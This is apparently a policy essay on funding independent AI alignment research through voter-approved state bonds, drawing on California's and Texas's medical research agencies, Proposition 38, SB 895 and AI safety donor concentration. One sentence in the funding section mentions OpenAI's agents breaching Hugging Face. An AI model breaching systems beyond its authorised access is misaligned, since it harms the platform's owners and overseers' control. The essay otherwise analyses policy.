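# Lessons from Bond-Funded State Research Agencies for Public AI Safety Funding

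## What a bond-funded research agency is, and why it matters for AI safety

Several US states pay for scientific research through voter-approved agencies that spend mostly borrowed money. California has done this for stem cell research since 2004, and Texans voted to do it for cancer research in 2007. So far the money has gone to medicine. This raises the question of who funds AI safety research, if not AI companies, and whether a state's voters could.

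AI safety is work to keep AI systems from doing harm. Alignment research is the part aimed at making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers and users intend, and at detecting when they do not. Much of this research concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, which only a handful of companies build. Research is independent if its funding, choice of questions and right to publish do not depend on a company that builds the systems studied. Employees of such a company can do excellent alignment research, but it is not independent in this sense.

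### From the ballot to the laboratory

The California and Texas agencies are mission agencies, meaning public bodies that fund research towards one stated goal. Following a dollar through one of them is the easiest way to see how it works.

A bond-funded research agency's funding begins as permission for the state to borrow. In California, that permission has so far come through ballot initiatives, which are laws that sponsors write and place before voters by petition. In Texas, the legislature drafts a constitutional amendment and voters accept or reject it. In both states, voters approve a limit on the debt, and the agency has nothing to spend until the state sells bonds.

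These are general obligation bonds, which the state repays with interest from general tax revenue. In California, they need voters' approval. Investors buy the bonds, and the proceeds go to the agency. The agency need not sell the bonds itself. Under the amendment that the Texas Legislature put to voters in 2019, the Texas Public Finance Authority sells bonds for the cancer agency and may issue at most $300 million of them a year.

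Next, a board decides what the dollar is for. It might set aside one sum for clinical trials and another for training young scientists, then invite proposals. Other scientists in the field score the proposals, a process called peer review, and the board considers these scores when making awards. A university laboratory wins a grant and spends the dollar on a salary or equipment.

The state must repay the money it borrows from bondholders. In *Proposition 38* (2026), the Legislative Analyst's Office, California's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, explains that repayment typically comes from the General Fund, which also pays for schools, health care and prisons. Repaying the state's newest research bond will take about 20 years.

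Bond funding appeals to researchers mostly because it lasts for years. Ordinary public funders wait for a new budget every year, whereas California's stem cell agency began with $3 billion to spread over at least ten years.

### The cases so far

| Agency or measure | Vote | Sum | Source of money | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Institute for Regenerative Medicine (CIRM) | 2004 and 2020 | $3 billion, then $5.5 billion | General obligation bonds | Running, with a $662 million research budget for 2026–27 |
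| Cancer Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (CPRIT) | 2007 and 2019 | $3 billion, then $3 billion more | General obligation bonds | Running |
| Dementia Prevention and Research Institute of Texas (DPRIT) | 2025 | $3 billion | General revenue | Stalled by a lawsuit and facing a repeal effort |
| Proposition 38, California (immunology) | November 2026 | $8.4 billion | General obligation bonds | Passed |
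| Foundation proposed in SB 895, California | Due March 2028 | $7.5 billion | Bonds, if voters agree | Signed by the governor, awaiting the vote |

CIRM is the oldest of these agencies. When it announced its 2026–27 budget, the largest in its history, CIRM (2026) said its grants had supported more than 100 clinical trials. Zimmer reported in *Voters in California Extend Life of Stem Cell Funding Agency* that the first $3 billion was running out when voters narrowly renewed the agency in 2020, with 51 percent in favor.

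CPRIT has won its public votes more easily. It was founded with 61 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Texas Proposition 15, Cancer Prevention and Research Institute Amendment (2007)*, and opened in 2009. In 2019, 64 percent of voters backed a second $3 billion, also according to Ballotpedia. By then CPRIT had awarded about 1,300 grants worth $2.2 billion, according to a bill analysis in the Texas Legislative Reference Library. The Texas Medical Association's *Texas Voters Approve Renewed Funding for Cancer Research* (2019) reported that the new money would last until at least 2032.

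DPRIT copies CPRIT's design and can award up to $300 million a year in competitive grants (Watson, *Moonshot Funding for Dementia*, 2026). Unlike CPRIT, it isn't funded by borrowing. The lawsuit against it describes its $3 billion as general revenue, which is money the state already has. About 70 percent of voters approved the fund in November 2025, but it was still stalled a year later, according to KRGV's *A $3 billion dementia fund languishes* (2026).

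The fund was frozen because, under the Texas rules then in force, a constitutional amendment could not take effect while the election result was being contested. A few plaintiffs without a lawyer had contested the result, alleging illegal votes. The Texas Tribune (2025) noted that the legislature had already changed the rule, but the change would not take effect until December 4, a month after the vote. In February 2026 a judge ruled against the plaintiffs, but the fund stayed frozen because the case was not over (Langford, *Despite court win, Texas dementia fund still paused*, 2026). By November its future depended on an appeals court and the legislature (Langford, *Texas’ $3B dementia fund languishes in court a year later*, 2026).

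Lawsuits delayed CIRM's operations for more than a year, and it got started on private donations and a state loan. A delay that long would be damaging in AI, where the models under study can become obsolete within a year.

Proposition 38, the newest measure to pass, won by 54 to 46 percent. Zinshteyn (2026), in *Voters approve Prop. 38, a billionaire-backed measure for health research*, reported that half the money will go to a single institute, and that the measure's author was the primary funder of the only institute known to qualify. A council of universities and research institutes will distribute the other half among its own members. This way of allocating money differs considerably from CIRM's, although the borrowing works the same way.

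SB 895 is the bond proposal that comes closest to covering AI. UC Irvine's *SB 895* lists "emerging technologies" among the fields the bond would support, along with health, wildfire and climate research. That phrase could cover alignment research but doesn't guarantee funding for it.

### Why California built a stem cell agency

Human embryonic stem cells can give rise to almost any tissue in the body, but deriving them destroys an embryo a few days old. The Institute of Medicine's *The California Institute for Regenerative Medicine* (2013), a review that CIRM requested, describes how this shaped federal funding. In 1995 Congress barred federal funding for research that creates or harms human embryos. The Clinton administration wrote guidelines in 2000 for research on the stem cells themselves, but left office before any grants went out. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal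 funding to research on cell lines that already existed.

The federal government was the country's largest funder of basic biomedical research, so its partial withdrawal left a large funding gap. Companies also hesitated because nobody knew what the rules would be. A coalition of Californian scientists, university leaders and patient advocates responded with Proposition 71, which supplied the $3 billion and wrote a right to conduct stem cell research into the state constitution.

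In 2009 President Obama again expanded federal support for embryonic stem cell research, although a court briefly halted it the following year. Meanwhile, scientists learned to reprogram adult cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, which made the field less dependent on embryos. By the time voters approved a second, larger sum for CIRM in 2020, the original reason for the agency had mostly gone, and its supporters cited other needs, such as continuing clinical trials.

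There is no comparable ban on alignment research. Federal agencies fund some of it, and New York State supports an AI research center. Advocates of public funding point instead to a lack of independence, since most of the money comes from AI companies or a few philanthropists.

### Who pays for alignment research

Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, compiles the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $566 million in AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million of that, or 72 percent. Most of Coefficient's own money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

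The expected total for 2026 is much higher, at roughly $1.85 billion. Coefficient accounts for $1 billion of that, and the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is second with $250 million.

These totals are rough. Many entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice, and Coefficient's $1 billion is for catastrophic risks generally. The bulletin also covers all of AI safety, so alignment research gets only part of the sum. These problems do little to weaken the finding that the money comes from few donors. If anything, a list of funds overstates the number of donors, because some give to more than one fund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, worth about $63 million, drew money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and again from Moskovitz. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund that expects to grant about $45 million in its first round.

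The companies' share is harder to estimate because the bulletin does not count what they spend on their own safety teams, which could be the largest item. Their gifts to outside researchers are easier to see. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, which started in 2023 with a little over $10 million and now seems to be winding down. Some of the same companies also contribute to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, so public sponsorship alone does not keep company money out.

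The same funders support FAR.AI, a research nonprofit that raised over $30 million in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the companies' AI Safety Fund among the nonprofit's five principal supporters.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that much supposedly independent AI evaluation is not independent. He criticizes a forum of twelve organizations that test AI systems and had called for "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He points to their shared donors and to people who move between organizations in the field, such as a chief executive who had advised OpenAI and then run the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a large funder. Bak-Coleman is openly hostile to the field, and shared funders are not evidence that anyone softened a finding.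 But they do show that much of the money could disappear if a few people changed their minds.

### Whether money is what the field lacks

The best argument for public money is that private money may rise and fall with the companies under study. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaching Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in Redwood Research, a nonprofit that depends on a grant from Coefficient, to help investigate. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Outside scrutiny of AI would then depend partly on AI companies' share prices.

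In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to AI as well. One commenter replied that funding might matter less if AI had stalled. That is a fair point, but a crash in share prices would not necessarily make existing systems safe, and a bond authorization would not shrink with the market.

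A state could also fund research at a scale that matters. CIRM's research budget for this one year is larger than the total in Manifund's tally for 2025, though only about a third of the total expected for 2026.

That growth is also the main reason for doubt. Anthropic has gone public, which meets part of Berger's condition. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their wealth, which the newsletter essay *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates at up to $37.8 billion, with no recipients named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended more than twice the upper figure. Coefficient is advertising for people to found new safety organizations and offers the largest of them $200 million or more. That looks more like a shortage of people and organizations able to use money than a shortage of money.

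Some fundable proposals go without money, at least among requests for tens of thousands of dollars. One $1 million round in 2026 drew 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, but the money covered only 33. Grantmakers may struggle to find and judge such proposals because most have tiny staffs. A state agency would have to recruit qualified reviewers from the same small field.

Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, argues that jobs and grants in AI safety reward researchers for avoiding ambitious problems. A public agency with a ten-year horizon might support more ambitious work, but this would help only if someone could tell which projects were worth funding. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, replying to Braun, thinks that one prominent ambitious program, the attempt to reverse-engineer the inner workings of neural networks, was probably bad for the field because of the other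 work its researchers could have done.

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that an evaluator that refuses company money may still need the company's permission to test a model before release. With a state grant, an alignment laboratory could buy equipment and start work on models whose weights are public, just as a stem cell laboratory could with a CIRM grant. But to work on the leading companies' unreleased systems, it would need their cooperation or a law that compels it.

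## How voters are asked to approve the money

Supporters of a research bond can get it onto California's ballot by writing it themselves and collecting signatures, or by persuading the legislature to write it. The route they choose also determines how much of the text anyone can change later. The drafters therefore make many of the decisions about a new agency before it hires any staff.

### Petition or legislature

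An initiative's sponsors file their text with the attorney general, who writes the title and summary that voters see. The sponsors then have six months to collect signatures. For the 2026 ballot they needed 546,651, or 5 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor. Klaus, Singer and Baldassare (2025), in *AI’s New Test on California’s Direct Democracy*, counted 2,152 initiatives since the process began in 1911. Only 19 percent gathered enough signatures, and voters passed 35 percent of the 401 that appeared on a ballot. Ballotpedia (2025) put the average cost of a California initiative campaign in 2024 at nearly $8.5 million, or about $15 for each required signature.

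Sponsors of a ballot initiative get a text that no legislator can edit before the vote, and they keep a lot of control afterwards. California's legislature can't amend an initiative without going back to the voters unless the initiative allows it, so sponsors write the rules for changing their own law. Proposition 71, which created CIRM, ruled out amendments for the first few years and then required 70 percent of both houses. Proposition 38, the immunology bond that passed in November 2026, is easier to amend. Under the California Secretary of State's *Text of Proposed Laws*, two-thirds of each house can amend it with the governor's signature, provided the change furthers the measure's purposes. These amendments can't change how the bond money is divided or what it may pay for, so legislators could tighten the reporting rules, for example, but couldn't move money from one recipient to another.

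When the legislature writes a bond measure, two-thirds of each house must agree on the text before voters see it. Any member whose vote is needed can ask for changes, and so can the interest groups those members listen to.

Texans cannot put statewide measures on the ballot by petition, so CPRIT's supporters had to win over legislators before they could ask voters. This has made the agency's rules easier to change. The state constitution authorizes the borrowing, but most of CPRIT's working rules are in ordinary statutes. The legislature rewrote them in 2013, after a scandal over grants, without needing another statewide vote or a supermajority set by the agency's founders.

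### How the votes have gone

| Measure | Route | Sum | In favor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California Proposition 71 (stem cells), 2004 | Petition | $3 billion | 59% |
| Texas Proposition 15 (cancer), 2007 | Legislature | $3 billion | 61% |
| New Jersey stem cell bond, 2007 | Legislature | $450 million | 47% |
| Texas cancer renewal, 2019 | Legislature | $3 billion | 64% |
| California Proposition 14 (stem cells), 2020 | Petition | $5.5 billion | 51% |
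| Texas dementia fund, 2025 | Legislature | $3 billion | About 70% |
| California Proposition 38 (immunology), 2026 | Petition | $8.4 billion | 54% |

The Daily Bruin's *Prop 38 passes, authorizing $8.4B bond for immunology and immunotherapy research* (2026) reported 54.2 percent in favor of Proposition 38 on November 9, six days after the election and the day the Associated Press called the race.

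The New Jersey bond was by far the smallest of the seven and the only one to fail. Voters rejected it on the same day in 2007 that Texans approved CPRIT, so the national mood can't explain the difference. Many observers blamed worry about the state's existing debts, which had little to do with stem cells.

Texans approve most of the constitutional amendments their legislature sends them, so the wide Texas margins are less impressive than they look. California's results are closer. Support for CIRM fell by eight points between 2004 and 2020, while the sum nearly doubled and the original reason for the agency faded. Proposition 38 later proposed more money than either CIRM measure and won a larger share of the vote than the renewal, so a large sum doesn't seem to rule out approval.

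California voters approved all three of the state's research initiatives, a good record given that about a third of initiatives pass. These results are weak evidence about how voters would treat a bond for AI research, because there are only three cases, all medical, and all had sponsors who could pay for a statewide campaign.

### Proposition 38 and the institute that fits it

Proposition 38 shows how much a sponsor can do by controlling a measure's text. Half of the $8.4 billion will go to an unnamed institute that meets a list of criteria. The California Department of Public Health has 90 days from the measure's effective date to sign an agreement with such an institute. Piedmont Exedra's *Is this proposition a $4 billion giveaway*, a reprint of an analysis by the news outlet CalMatters, compared the criteria with public records and concluded that they very likely exclude every institute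 in the state except the California Institute for Immunology and Immunotherapy at UCLA.

| Criterion in Proposition 38 | The institute at UCLA |
| --- | --- |
| A nonprofit that specializes in immunology and existed by January 1, 2025 | Became a nonprofit in 2022 |
| An affiliation, agreed by the same date, with a University of California campus whose health system has more than 35,000 inpatient admissions and 3.5 million outpatient visits a year | UCLA has at least 46,000 admissions and 4.1 million visits |
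| A research site of at least 200,000 square feet | Will occupy 360,000 to 500,000 square feet |
| At least $250 million in gifts or fundraising commitments | Has received a reported $250 million |
| At least $50 million committed to a "rapid vaccine development program" and $50 million to a "microbiome research program" | Its co-founder's gifts support two programs with almost the same descriptions |
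| Several senior people from the campus on its board | Four UCLA administrators, including the chancellor |

Only UCLA has enough patients to meet the threshold. Of the other campuses, UC San Francisco comes closest, with 3.4 million outpatient visits. It could pass the threshold in a year or two, but an institute there would still need an affiliation agreement dating from before 2025.

Those dates probably do as much as the numbers to keep out competitors. The sponsor filed the measure in 2025, after the deadline for having an affiliation agreement, so immunologists without one could not have qualified, no matter how much money they raised or how large a building they leased.

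The sponsor was Gary K. Michelson, a billionaire physician and inventor who co-founded the institute at UCLA, chairs its board and has given it at least $120 million. Michelson and a nonprofit he founded also gave at least $8.2 million to the campaign for Proposition 38. Meyer Luskin, another co-founder of the institute, gave the campaign at least $5 million. *Prop 38*, a voter guide from GrowSF, an advocacy group that urged a "no" vote, points out that all the money on the state's list of top donors to the campaign came from these two men.

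Together they spent at least $13.2 million, and their institute stands to receive about $4.2 billion, more than $300 for each dollar they spent. The institute is a nonprofit and must spend the money on research, so this isn't a personal payout. Michelson may well believe that immunology is the best use of public money and that his institute is the best place for that research. Even so, he wrote the eligibility rules, helped pay for the campaign and chairs the board of the likely winner.

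The campaign's spokesperson, Claudia Briggs, denied that the language was uniquely tailored to one institute. The chosen institute would need to focus on immunology, already have money and laboratory space, and have a close relationship with a university campus. Briggs said these criteria were there so that the institute could start work immediately. She said the campaign couldn't say which institutes might qualify.

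This defense works for some of the criteria, since a state giving an institute $4.2 billion has good reason to want a building and a track record. It's much harder to see why readiness would require at least $50 million for a microbiome program, or a hospital system slightly busier than San Francisco's. A UCLA spokesperson confirmed that no other nonprofit affiliated with the university could meet the conditions. If the aim was to find a well-prepared institute, the measure could have set lower minimums and let the health department choose among several applicants. If no institute qualifies, the department can loosen the criteria, but only as much as needed to find one that does.

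The state voter guide's pages on the measure, the California Secretary of State's *Authorizes Bonds for Immunology Medical Research*, disclosed that half the money would go to one institute affiliated with the University of California but did not name it. Neither the argument in favor nor the argument against mentioned Michelson, so a voter who read only the guide could not connect the sponsor with the money. Sarah Hill, a political scientist at Cal State Fullerton, suggested to CalMatters that the backers hoped voters would "just think it sounds nice."

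#### The other half of the money

The remaining $4.2 billion is for competitive grants, but only institutions with a seat on the grant council can win them. The chancellors of seven University of California campuses each appoint one member. Those seven appoint 10 to 15 more from universities and research institutes outside the UC system, so in effect they decide which other institutions in California may apply. UC Merced, UC Santa Barbara and UC Santa Cruz have no seat and no way to get one, so their researchers can't win a grant. Members must stay out of decisions on their own employers' grants, but they can vote on all the others.

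The favored institute also influences this half. UCLA's representative is the council's first chair, and the council must confer with the institute before making final decisions on grants. Every grantee must offer the institute a chance to take part in the research, and must offer UCLA, which the measure names here, a chance to take part in any clinical trials. The institute also reviews every agreement to license or sell an invention from the grants.

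The public has little control over the institute. Under Proposition 38, it is not a public agency for any purpose of state law, which exempts it from California's laws on public records, open meetings and officials' conflicts of interest. It must still publish a report and pay for an independent audit every year. The health department reviews the funding agreement every five years and can end it only for a failure that "substantially and materially frustrates" the law's purposes, after giving the institute a chance to fix the problem.

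A sponsor with less control over the text might have had to give up some of these provisions. Robert Kaplan, a former associate director at the National Institutes of Health, objected publicly to concentrating so much money in one place when California had immunologists at many institutions. Kaplan or one of those institutions could have asked a legislature for an amendment, but with an initiative they could only urge people to vote against the whole measure, including the parts they liked.

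The argument over who benefits continued after the measure passed. NPR reported the result under the headline *California voters pass billionaire's measure to bankroll his own medical lab* (Dembosky, 2026). People will associate the institute with that description for years, even if its research turns out to be excellent.

### SB 895's slower route

During Michelson's campaign, state senator Scott Wiener was trying to get a broader science bond through the legislature. His bill, SB 895, would set up a state foundation to fund many fields, partly to replace research grants that the Trump administration had cut. The UCSD Guardian's *Sen. Wiener announces $23 billion bond to fund science research* (2026) reported that the bill started with a third of the legislature as co-authors. The University of California sponsored the bill, and the union representing its graduate student workers supported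 it.

The bill still shrank by two-thirds. By May the sum was down to $12 billion, and the Senate passed that version 29 to 9. The bill then stalled in the Assembly and missed the June deadline for the November 2026 ballot. Piedmont Exedra's *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?* explains that the Assembly's priority for that ballot was an $11.25 billion housing bond, which housing supporters feared voters would reject if another large bond appeared beside it. Wiener later confirmed that this had been a concern. The housing bond had already lost its place in 2024, when legislative leaders made room for two $10 billion bonds, one for schools and one for climate projects.

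Legislators cut the science bond again, to $5 billion, before a late deal with the governor raised it to $7.5 billion and moved the public vote to March 7, 2028. LegiScan's *California Science and Health Research Bond Act* (2026) records final votes on August 31 of 67 to 6 in the Assembly and 28 to 9 in the Senate, where the bond had one vote more than the required two-thirds.

Supporters of the housing bond could keep Wiener's bill off their ballot, but not Proposition 38, which Michelson's signatures had qualified. Wiener's coalition, which by the end included the state's largest university system and leaders of both houses, got a smaller sum and a vote 16 months later, which it still has to win.

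The legislative route produced a much more open text. No single institute gets half the money, and the bill lists the recipients of reserved sums, including $250 million for University of California buildings and $750 million for California State University buildings.

#### Whether SB 895 could pay for AI research

AI research appears to be eligible as one of the bill's "emerging technologies," and on other grounds too. The version that became law, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, lists 14 fields, from cancer to earthquakes, without mentioning AI. But the list begins with "including, but not limited to," so it doesn't exclude other fields. AI research could also qualify through the sectors that the governor's business office selects for growth in its economic plan, which the office can update.

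The foundation must give priority to research that has lost federal funding and to research that helps California's economy grow. A university laboratory that had lost its federal grant for AI safety would have a good case under the first priority. A new alignment program would have to argue that it creates jobs, or hope that the foundation's council treats AI safety as a separate priority. Peer reviewers will also score proposals partly on their benefit to the population's health and well-being, and an alignment researcher could use that criterion to support a proposal.

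The omission of AI doesn't seem to come from a lack of interest. Wiener also wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of frontier models that the governor vetoed. The University of California's case for the bond, *UC sponsors SB 895 to place a $23 billion bond*, lists artificial intelligence among the fields where federal money drives breakthroughs. But a coalition built around lost medical and climate grants had no particular reason to use its bargaining power on AI.

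Proposition 38 keeps its money away from for-profit companies, whereas SB 895 lets private research companies apply, which is another problem for anyone who wants independent research. An AI developer could seek a grant for its own safety team, and might well have the strongest proposal because it has the models and computing power. The foundation's council could write rules against this, but the list of eligible recipients doesn't require it to.

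### What campaigns promise

Voters need a reason to borrow billions for research, and medical campaigns have a simple one, the prospect of cures. The 2004 campaign for Proposition 71 told Californians that stem cells could lead to treatments and cures for cancer, diabetes, Alzheimer's, Parkinson's and many other conditions. Its advertisements featured the actors Michael J. Fox, who has Parkinson's, and Christopher Reeve, who was paralyzed. According to the initiative's own findings, about half of the state's families might benefit. Supporters also predicted that the state would get much of its money back through royalties and lower health care costs.

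Most of these statements used "could" or "might" and were defensible as claims about what was possible. But people have judged CIRM by cures ever since. In 2018 the San Francisco Chronicle found the agency's results limited compared with the campaign's promises. An agency can fund good science for a decade, train hundreds of researchers and still do badly when judged by cures, because a treatment often takes longer than a decade to get from a laboratory to a patient.

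The Proposition 38 campaign made similar promises. The California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 38* told voters that the measure "could save your life and the life of someone you love." It also described the bond as designed to have no net cost to taxpayers, because recipients must give the state 10 percent of their revenue from discoveries. The Legislative Analyst's Office was more careful in the same voter guide, calling the revenue amount uncertain and warning that it could take decades to offset the cost of the bond.

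Promises like these can end up in the law. The campaign emphasized cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, which are common and frightening. The measure reserves at least $4.2 billion for those three diseases, and the grant council must also give highest priority to projects that could yield the most immediate therapies. An immunologist with a better idea about kidney disease, or a basic question about how immune cells work, will be at a disadvantage until the money runs out.

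Kaplan, who wrote the official argument against the measure, called this "ballot-box science" and argued that it favors visible topics over the best scientific opportunities. Kaplan preferred an agency like the one in Wiener's bill, which could change its priorities as the science changed. Kaplan's objection to fixing research topics by popular vote is strong, but a broad agency might give AI alignment nothing, so supporters of a neglected field have an understandable reason to want it named in the text.

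### AI on the California ballot

Several sponsors tried to put AI measures before California's voters in 2026, mostly to regulate the technology. Alexander Oldham's initiative came closest to creating a safety agency, proposing a California AI Safety Commission. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), its seven members could have reviewed companies' safety plans, audited them and, in limited circumstances, delayed an expansion of a model's capabilities. Fines could have reached 20 percent of a company's revenue in California, and executives could have faced prison for some willful violations. Fees on the companies would have covered the commission's costs. The commission would have regulated companies but would not have awarded research grants.

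The initiative to establish an AI safety commission in California never reached the ballot. According to Ballotpedia's *California Establish AI Safety Commission Initiative (2026)*, Oldham filed it on December 1, 2025, the state cleared it for signature gathering on February 5, and Oldham withdrew it on February 26. Whatever the reason for the withdrawal, three weeks is very little time to raise the money to gather half a million signatures.

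OpenAI had more money but also gave up its initiative. In December 2025 it proposed an initiative on safety controls for companion chatbots, two months after the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media had released its own. The two sponsors then merged their measures, as Johnson (2026) reported in January. Other advocates remained opposed. When OpenAI dropped the initiative in February, Fairplay (2026), which campaigns against marketing to children, said in a joint statement with the youth-led group Encode AI that a broad coalition had been ready to oppose the measure. The two groups objected to "industry writing its own rules."

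Klaus and colleagues note that California lets sponsors withdraw an initiative before the election, which gives them time to strike a deal with the legislature. Supporters of an alignment research bond could start collecting signatures for their own measure and offer to drop it if legislators wrote an acceptable one. The threat would be credible only if they could afford to go through with it.

#### Who would pay for an AI safety campaign, and who would fight it

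Michelson and Luskin's $13.2 million would be a small sum for the largest donors to AI safety. Dustin Moskovitz, for example, could easily pay for a whole campaign. But these donors already fund many of the organizations that would apply for the state's money. If Moskovitz paid for an initiative and a nonprofit he supports then won a large grant, critics would make the same complaint they made about Michelson. They might have less evidence if the initiative's text contained no narrow criteria, but the connection would still be easy to publicize.

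Seeking money from other donors doesn't necessarily help. One of the other AI initiatives aimed to make research charities keep using their assets for their original purposes, when critics said OpenAI's restructuring abandoned its charitable mission. Its supporters published an open letter asking for money from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin. Musk and Zuckerberg run companies that compete with OpenAI.

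AI companies would have less reason to fight a research bond than to fight Oldham's commission, because a grant program can't fine them or delay a release. A bond would also be a less obvious target for the Trump administration, which ordered legal challenges to burdensome state AI laws in December 2025. Companies might even support a bond, since it would pay for research they could use and supporting it would look better than opposing it. In that case, the risk is in how the initiative is drafted. For example, an initiative might reserve half its money for an existing nonprofit with its own computing cluster, a university partner and testing agreements with two frontier developers. Each condition sounds like a sensible test of quality, but together they might fit only one organization, and the developers would have helped decide which one by choosing whom to sign agreements with.

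Companies would also influence a bill written in the legislature. Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all took positions on SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it. But legislative bargaining gives opponents a chance to change individual clauses, and it leaves a public record of votes and amendments.

#### What the campaign could honestly promise

An AI safety campaign would have no equivalent of the cancer survivor who credits a treatment with saving her life. When alignment research works, it usually prevents something bad, and it's very hard to show that a particular grant did so. The campaign would also have no discounted drugs to offer voters, and probably few royalties.

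A state research agency couldn't keep the obvious promise to voters, that their money will make AI safe, because it would have no say over what companies build or release. It would also be easier to judge a failure than CIRM. Slow progress towards a cure is disappointing, but a serious AI accident in the agency's fifth year would look like proof of failure, even if the company responsible had ignored everything the agency's grantees published.

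A campaign could make more modest promises to voters: every result would be public, AI companies would not choose the questions, and the state would have its own experts to consult when a company says its model is safe. An agency could keep these promises and an auditor could check them, but they might not win many votes.

Public opinion on AI gives little guidance on whether voters would approve an AI bond. In the summer of 2025, Klaus and colleagues asked Californians how concerned they were about family members using AI for social companionship. About 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned and 43 percent were not. The question covers only one use of AI, and somebody who worries about chatbots may still see no reason to borrow billions for research on them. The same researchers' polling on initiatives in general is more useful. Voters think special interests have too much influence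 over the process, and they tend to vote "no" when in doubt. Many consider who supports and opposes a measure when deciding. Nurses and patient groups endorse medical bonds, but many of the best-qualified endorsers of an AI bond would work for AI companies or be paid by the field's few large donors.

The campaign would also have to decide how specifically to describe the research. Promising money for "AI safety" in general would leave the agency free to follow the field, but a company could describe a great deal of ordinary product work in those terms. Naming particular methods would make the text harder to abuse, but it would go out of date much faster than a list of diseases. Cancer will still be a problem in ten years, whereas an alignment technique that looks promising in 2028 may be useless on the models of 2030. If the measure copied Proposition 38's ban on changing what the money is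 for, the legislature could not redirect it.

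## How the borrowing works and what it costs

Voters who approve a research bond commit the state to decades of repayments. The state sells the bonds in batches as the agency needs money, and pays interest only on the ones it has sold. Proposition 71 let the state sell up to $350 million of bonds a year for CIRM, plus any unused allowance from earlier years.

### What a billion dollars costs

Suppose a state borrows a sum P at a yearly interest rate r and repays it in n equal annual payments. Each payment A is:

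A = P·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At interest rate r, a dollar due in one year is worth 1/(1 + r) dollars to the lender today, a dollar due in two years is worth 1/(1 + r)^2, and so on. The payments are fair if all n of them together are worth P today. Adding up the series and solving for A gives the formula.

If a state borrows $1 billion at 4 percent and repays it in equal yearly payments over 20 years, each payment is $40 million / (1 − 1.04^−20), or about $74 million, and the state repays $1.47 billion in all. The interest portion of the payment falls from $40 million in the first year to under $3 million in the last.

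| Borrowing | Rate and term | Yearly payment | Total repaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example, $1 billion | 4%, 20 years | $74 million | $1.47 billion |
| Proposition 38, $8.4 billion | About 20 years | $500–600 million | $10–12 billion |
| SB 895 at $12 billion | 4.25%, 30 years | $715 million | $21.5 billion |
| SB 895 at $12 billion, higher rate | 5%, 30 years | $781 million | $23.4 billion |
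| SB 895 as passed, $7.5 billion | 4.25%, 30 years | $447 million | $13.4 billion |

The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated the yearly figure for Proposition 38, and the total is 20 times that. Both $12 billion rows come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 895 (Wiener)* (2026), and the formula reproduces them almost exactly. The last row applies the committee's main assumptions to the smaller bond that Californians will vote on in 2028.

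SB 895 looks much more expensive per dollar than Proposition 38, mostly because of the longer term. Over 20 years at the same rate, the $12 billion version would have cost about $18 billion instead of $21.5 billion, but the yearly payment would have risen to about $900 million. Legislators who want a low yearly payment have a reason to choose the longer term, even though taxpayers pay more in total.

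These totals, including $1.47 billion for $1 billion of research, are correct but exaggerate the real cost of borrowing, because a dollar paid in 2046 will buy less than a dollar today. The Legislative Analyst's Office expects Proposition 38 to cost about 10 percent more than paying in cash, after adjusting for inflation. The premium in the $1 billion example is similar if inflation runs at just under 3 percent a year.

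California can afford another bond of this kind. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Overview of State Bond Debt* (2026), the state is repaying about $80 billion of bonds from the General Fund and has permission to sell about $40 billion more. Repayments take about $6 billion a year, or 3 percent of General Fund revenue, which is below the historical average of about 4 percent. Proposition 38 will add roughly a quarter of a percentage point to that share, and a $1 billion bond for alignment research would add about a seventh as much.

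Not all the borrowed money reaches researchers. *Budget Presentation* (Lewis, 2025) breaks down the $5.5 billion that voters approved for CIRM in 2020. About $4.9 billion is for grants, and most of the rest is for running the agency and checking on grantees. Another $100 million of the borrowed money pays for selling the bonds and for some of the early interest on them.

#### When companies benefit

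Interest on state bonds is usually exempt from federal income tax, so investors accept a lower rate. Under federal law, the interest generally becomes taxable if private users get more than 10 percent of the proceeds and private payments also cover or secure more than 10 percent of the debt. Nonprofits usually count as private users under this rule. Loans of the proceeds to private borrowers have a tighter limit of $5 million or 5 percent of the proceeds, whichever is less.

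A grant to a company usually fits the tax exemption, because taxpayers repay the bond. Loans and royalties are harder to fit because they bring private money back to the state. SB 895 allows loans to companies, and KQED's *$7.5B California Science Agency Plan Free From Trump’s Influence* (2026) reported that the new agency would write rules for sharing in the profits from inventions. The state may have to sell taxable bonds for some of this work. Proposition 71 addressed this problem by allowing CIRM to use both taxable and tax-exempt bonds.

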